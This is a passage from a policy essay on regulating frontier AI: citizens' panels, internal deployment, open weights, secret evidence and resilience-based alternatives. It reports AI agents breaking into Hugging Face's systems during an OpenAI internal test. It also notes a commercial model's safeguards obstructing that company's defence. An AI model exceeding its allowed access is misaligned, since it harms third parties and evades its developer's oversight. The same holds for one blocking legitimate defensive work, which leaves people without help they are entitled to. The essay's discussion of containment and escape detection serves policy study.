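A standing panel on AI would save the months that organisers spend finding and briefing people. Its members could set limits on acceptable risk each year and meet at short notice when a model came close to one. Such a panel would have had time to hear the evidence in the 27 days between OpenAI's first warning about Astra and the release.

Members who serve longer learn more, but companies can lobby them more easily and they may start to think like officials. Eastern Belgium deals with this by replacing part of the council every six months. The parliament must give reasons but need not follow the advice, so in Arnstein's terms it keeps the power to decide. It still can't ignore the advice without explanation, as the Commission could with its panel. Eastern Belgium has only 80,000 people, so its experience doesn't show whether such a panel could resist pressure from a company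 worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

### When harm comes before release

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI said the agents responsible were built on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful, unreleased model (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). OpenAI had been running an internal test. Ten members of the House noted in a letter that OpenAI had been unaware of the breach for about a week (FedScoop, *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*). A rule requiring approval before release would not have applied to the unreleased model, because nobody had yet asked to release it.

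Researchers had warned about this gap more than a year earlier. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report from Apollo Research, described how companies' internal use of advanced systems could lead to a loss of control. After the incident, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued in Fortune (2026) that testing tied to release dates ignores developers' extensive internal use of their newest models. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, published by the Brennan Center for Justice, also argues for safeguards that cover risky uses out of public view as well as public releases.

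Internal use can be riskier than public use of the same model. Kwon and Casper explain that companies often give their staff versions that haven't been trained to refuse harmful requests. An internal model may also be able to change the company's code or start training runs, which customers' chatbots can't do. Companies have strong reasons to use their best models internally, since a model that speeds up research helps them build the next one. IAPS's *Scaling Securely* reports that companies run their most capable models internally for weeks before release.

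Kwon and Casper examined how four laws and bills from 2025 treat companies' internal use of AI models. Officials in California and New York receive summaries of the risks, but not the test data behind them. Neither state defines how "extensively" a company must use a model before some of the duties apply. The penalties in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill apply only to models that developers release, and officials would have to know which company to ask before they could demand its code. Customers and journalists often notice when a released model misbehaves, but nobody outside the company can notice when an internal one does unless it reaches someone else's systems.

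Congress could move the burden of proof earlier, as the SAFE AI Act would by requiring tests before internal use. But the July incident happened during a test, and developers would have to run the required tests on models that nobody has yet shown to be safe.

One possible answer comes from drug law, which requires companies to submit their plans to the FDA before they test a drug on people. An AI developer could likewise have to show that it can contain a model before testing the model's most dangerous abilities. It would have to show only that the test environment was secure and that staff would quickly notice an escape, which is much easier than proving the model safe before there are any test results.

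The Centre for Future Generations goes further and wants governments to define some systems as too risky to develop at all. This would also address Carpenter and Ezell's concern about theft before release, but officials would have to judge a model before it existed, as they would under a ban on superintelligence.

### Models that nobody can recall

Some developers publish a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can then download the open-weight model, change it and run it on their own computers. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can monitor how customers use it and cut off their access. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* notes that developers lose both powers once the weights are public.

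The difference affects how much risk a regulator should accept. In the release example the cut-off was *B*/(*B* + *L*). Suppose the authorities can recall a harmful model after only a fraction *r* of the loss *L* has occurred. The cut-off then rises to

*B*/(*B* + *rL*).

With *B* = 1 and *L* = 99, if a recall prevents 90% of the loss, *r* is 0.1 and the cut-off rises from 1% to about 9%. A model with a 0.5% to 5% chance of being harmful would then be acceptable on the developer's own servers, but the same evidence would not justify publishing its weights. For some harms, a recall makes little difference to either kind of model. For example, a user who has already obtained instructions for a pathogen would still have them after the model was switched off.

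A developer that wants to publish a model's weights also has fewer arguments for its safety case. It can't rely on monitoring, because users run the model themselves, or on training the model to refuse, because users can undo that training. It would mostly have to make an inability argument, showing that the model lacks dangerous abilities even after someone modifies it.

Approval rules for closed models may buy only limited time. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. If that average held for Astra, somebody could publish an equally capable open-weight model around January 2027. Many of the leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and American approval rules could not stop those companies from publishing. Ellen Goodman of Rutgers Law School said at a panel that "No one knows how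 to deal with distributed open weight models", according to Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming 'Tokenocracy' Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026).

Four months can still be valuable. NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, observes that what closed models can do is a good indicator of what open ones will do later. Officials who test closed models carefully get an early warning, and software companies can use the time to fix the flaws that a new model can exploit. Open weights also aid public scrutiny, because outside researchers can examine a model without asking its developer.

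### Evidence that can't be public

A citizens' panel can't give informed consent to a risk if officials hide the evidence, but a full account of how a model helped design a weapon could help someone build one. Secrecy can also protect officials from criticism. The White House decided to keep secret its framework for reviewing frontier models, including the criteria.

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that such reviews are reasonable and proposes publishing the thresholds but not the methods. The government has done this for decades with encryption. Export rules stated the key length above which controls applied, while officials' assessments stayed classified. For AI, the government could publish the abilities that trigger a review and keep the test questions secret. Developers would then know when to expect a review, and voters could debate whether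 the threshold was too high.

Lawmakers have also held private discussions that had little to do with dangerous information. In 2023 the Senate held nine closed "AI Insight Forums" with technology executives and others. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, point out that the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 held public hearings even though its subject was terrorism. They believe the closed forums contributed to the failure of several AI bills. That is hard to show, since Republicans had also left negotiations, but the closed forums did give the public less chance to follow the arguments.

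Where secrecy is necessary, a panel whose members have security clearances could read the test results and question the people who ran the tests. But vetting can take months, and it tends to exclude people with relatives abroad, debts or criminal records, so the panel would no longer mirror the population. Its members also couldn't tell the public what had persuaded them.

A redacted summary lets ordinary people take part, but whoever writes it can leave out inconvenient facts. In American criminal cases, a 1980 law lets prosecutors replace classified evidence with a summary only if a judge finds that it gives the defendant substantially the same ability to mount a defence. An independent reviewer with access to everything could apply a similar test to AI, and certify a summary only if a panel reading it could judge the risk about as well as one reading the full report.

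A panel can decide much of what it has to without the secret details. It needs to know how likely a disaster is, how many people it could kill and what the model's benefits are. Cleared experts could estimate *p* and the panel could set the cut-off. The panel would still have to trust the experts, so it should be able to choose some of them, much as Philadelphia's residents hired their own planners. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects governments to treat frontier AI as a security matter and wants safeguards that distribute some of the resulting power. Letting the panel choose some of the experts would partly meet that concern.

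### Resilience and permissionless innovation

Critics of requiring approval before release see these difficulties as reasons to rely on other methods. In a 2024 essay, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that safety is not a property of a model. A model can write a persuasive email without any information about whether the sender wants to sell shoes or steal passwords, so no test of the model alone can show that it is safe. They would rely more on defences outside the model, such as filters that catch fraudulent emails.

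Their longer essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) disputes the importance of speed. Companies may release new models every few weeks, but organisations take years to build products around them and change how people work, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Society therefore has more time to adapt than the release dates suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe reliably enough to justify severe restrictions. They prefer to make society more resilient, meaning better able to withstand harm and recover from it, through stronger cyber defences, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and more expertise in government. They think that limiting powerful models to a few organisations would concentrate power and make everyone depend on the same few safeguards.

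The response to the Hugging Face attack gives them some support. According to CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, Hugging Face asked a commercial frontier model for help, but the model's safeguards got in the way, so the company turned to a Chinese open-source model. CEPA warns that government scrutiny could delay the models that defenders need.

In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), Adam Thierer argues more broadly that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that anyone who wants to stop them should have to show serious harm. He reasons that nobody can foresee the best uses of a general technology, so a rule that makes innovators justify each use in advance will prevent many uses that nobody ever learns about. His main example is the internet, which American companies could build on in the 1990s without asking a regulator first. He would deal with harms as they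 appear, through lawsuits, consumer protection law and insurance, but he accepts precaution for harms that are immediate, irreversible and catastrophic.

Slow adoption protects people only from harms that depend on adoption. The July break-in involved a model that no customer had adopted, but it still affected another company. Resilience works best against harms that are small and frequent enough to learn from, such as online fraud. A society can't use trial and error to improve its defences against an engineered pandemic if the first one kills millions.

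Doubts about probabilities aren't a reason to favour release either, because the decision depends on the default when nobody can estimate *p* reliably. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is more useful as a warning against false precision than as a reason to prefer one default.

Resilience also shifts costs to potential victims. Hugging Face, for example, would have to pay for stronger defences because OpenAI's tests might go wrong, even though OpenAI created that risk and was better placed to prevent it. Still, governments can use both approaches. A short delay before release gives defenders time to prepare, and developers can give them early access to the model.

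Thierer's exception for catastrophes narrows the dispute, but he would still put the burden of proof on whoever claims that one is coming. With a frontier model, the company that wants to release it holds most of the evidence. The after-the-fact remedies he favors are also weaker for frontier models than they were for the early internet, because a developer may be unable to pay for a disaster and nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once it is released.

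Some critics also worry about public participation. Schlott's *The Biggest AI Risk May Be the Rush to Regulate It* quotes the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who supports some regulation but is "terrified of what the democratic process does" when people are afraid of something they don't understand. Etzioni expects politicians to exploit that fear to win elections. His worry is reasonable for campaigns and quick polls, but we have less reason to apply it to deliberation. In Taiwan's assembly, support for most of the strict measures fell slightly after discussion.
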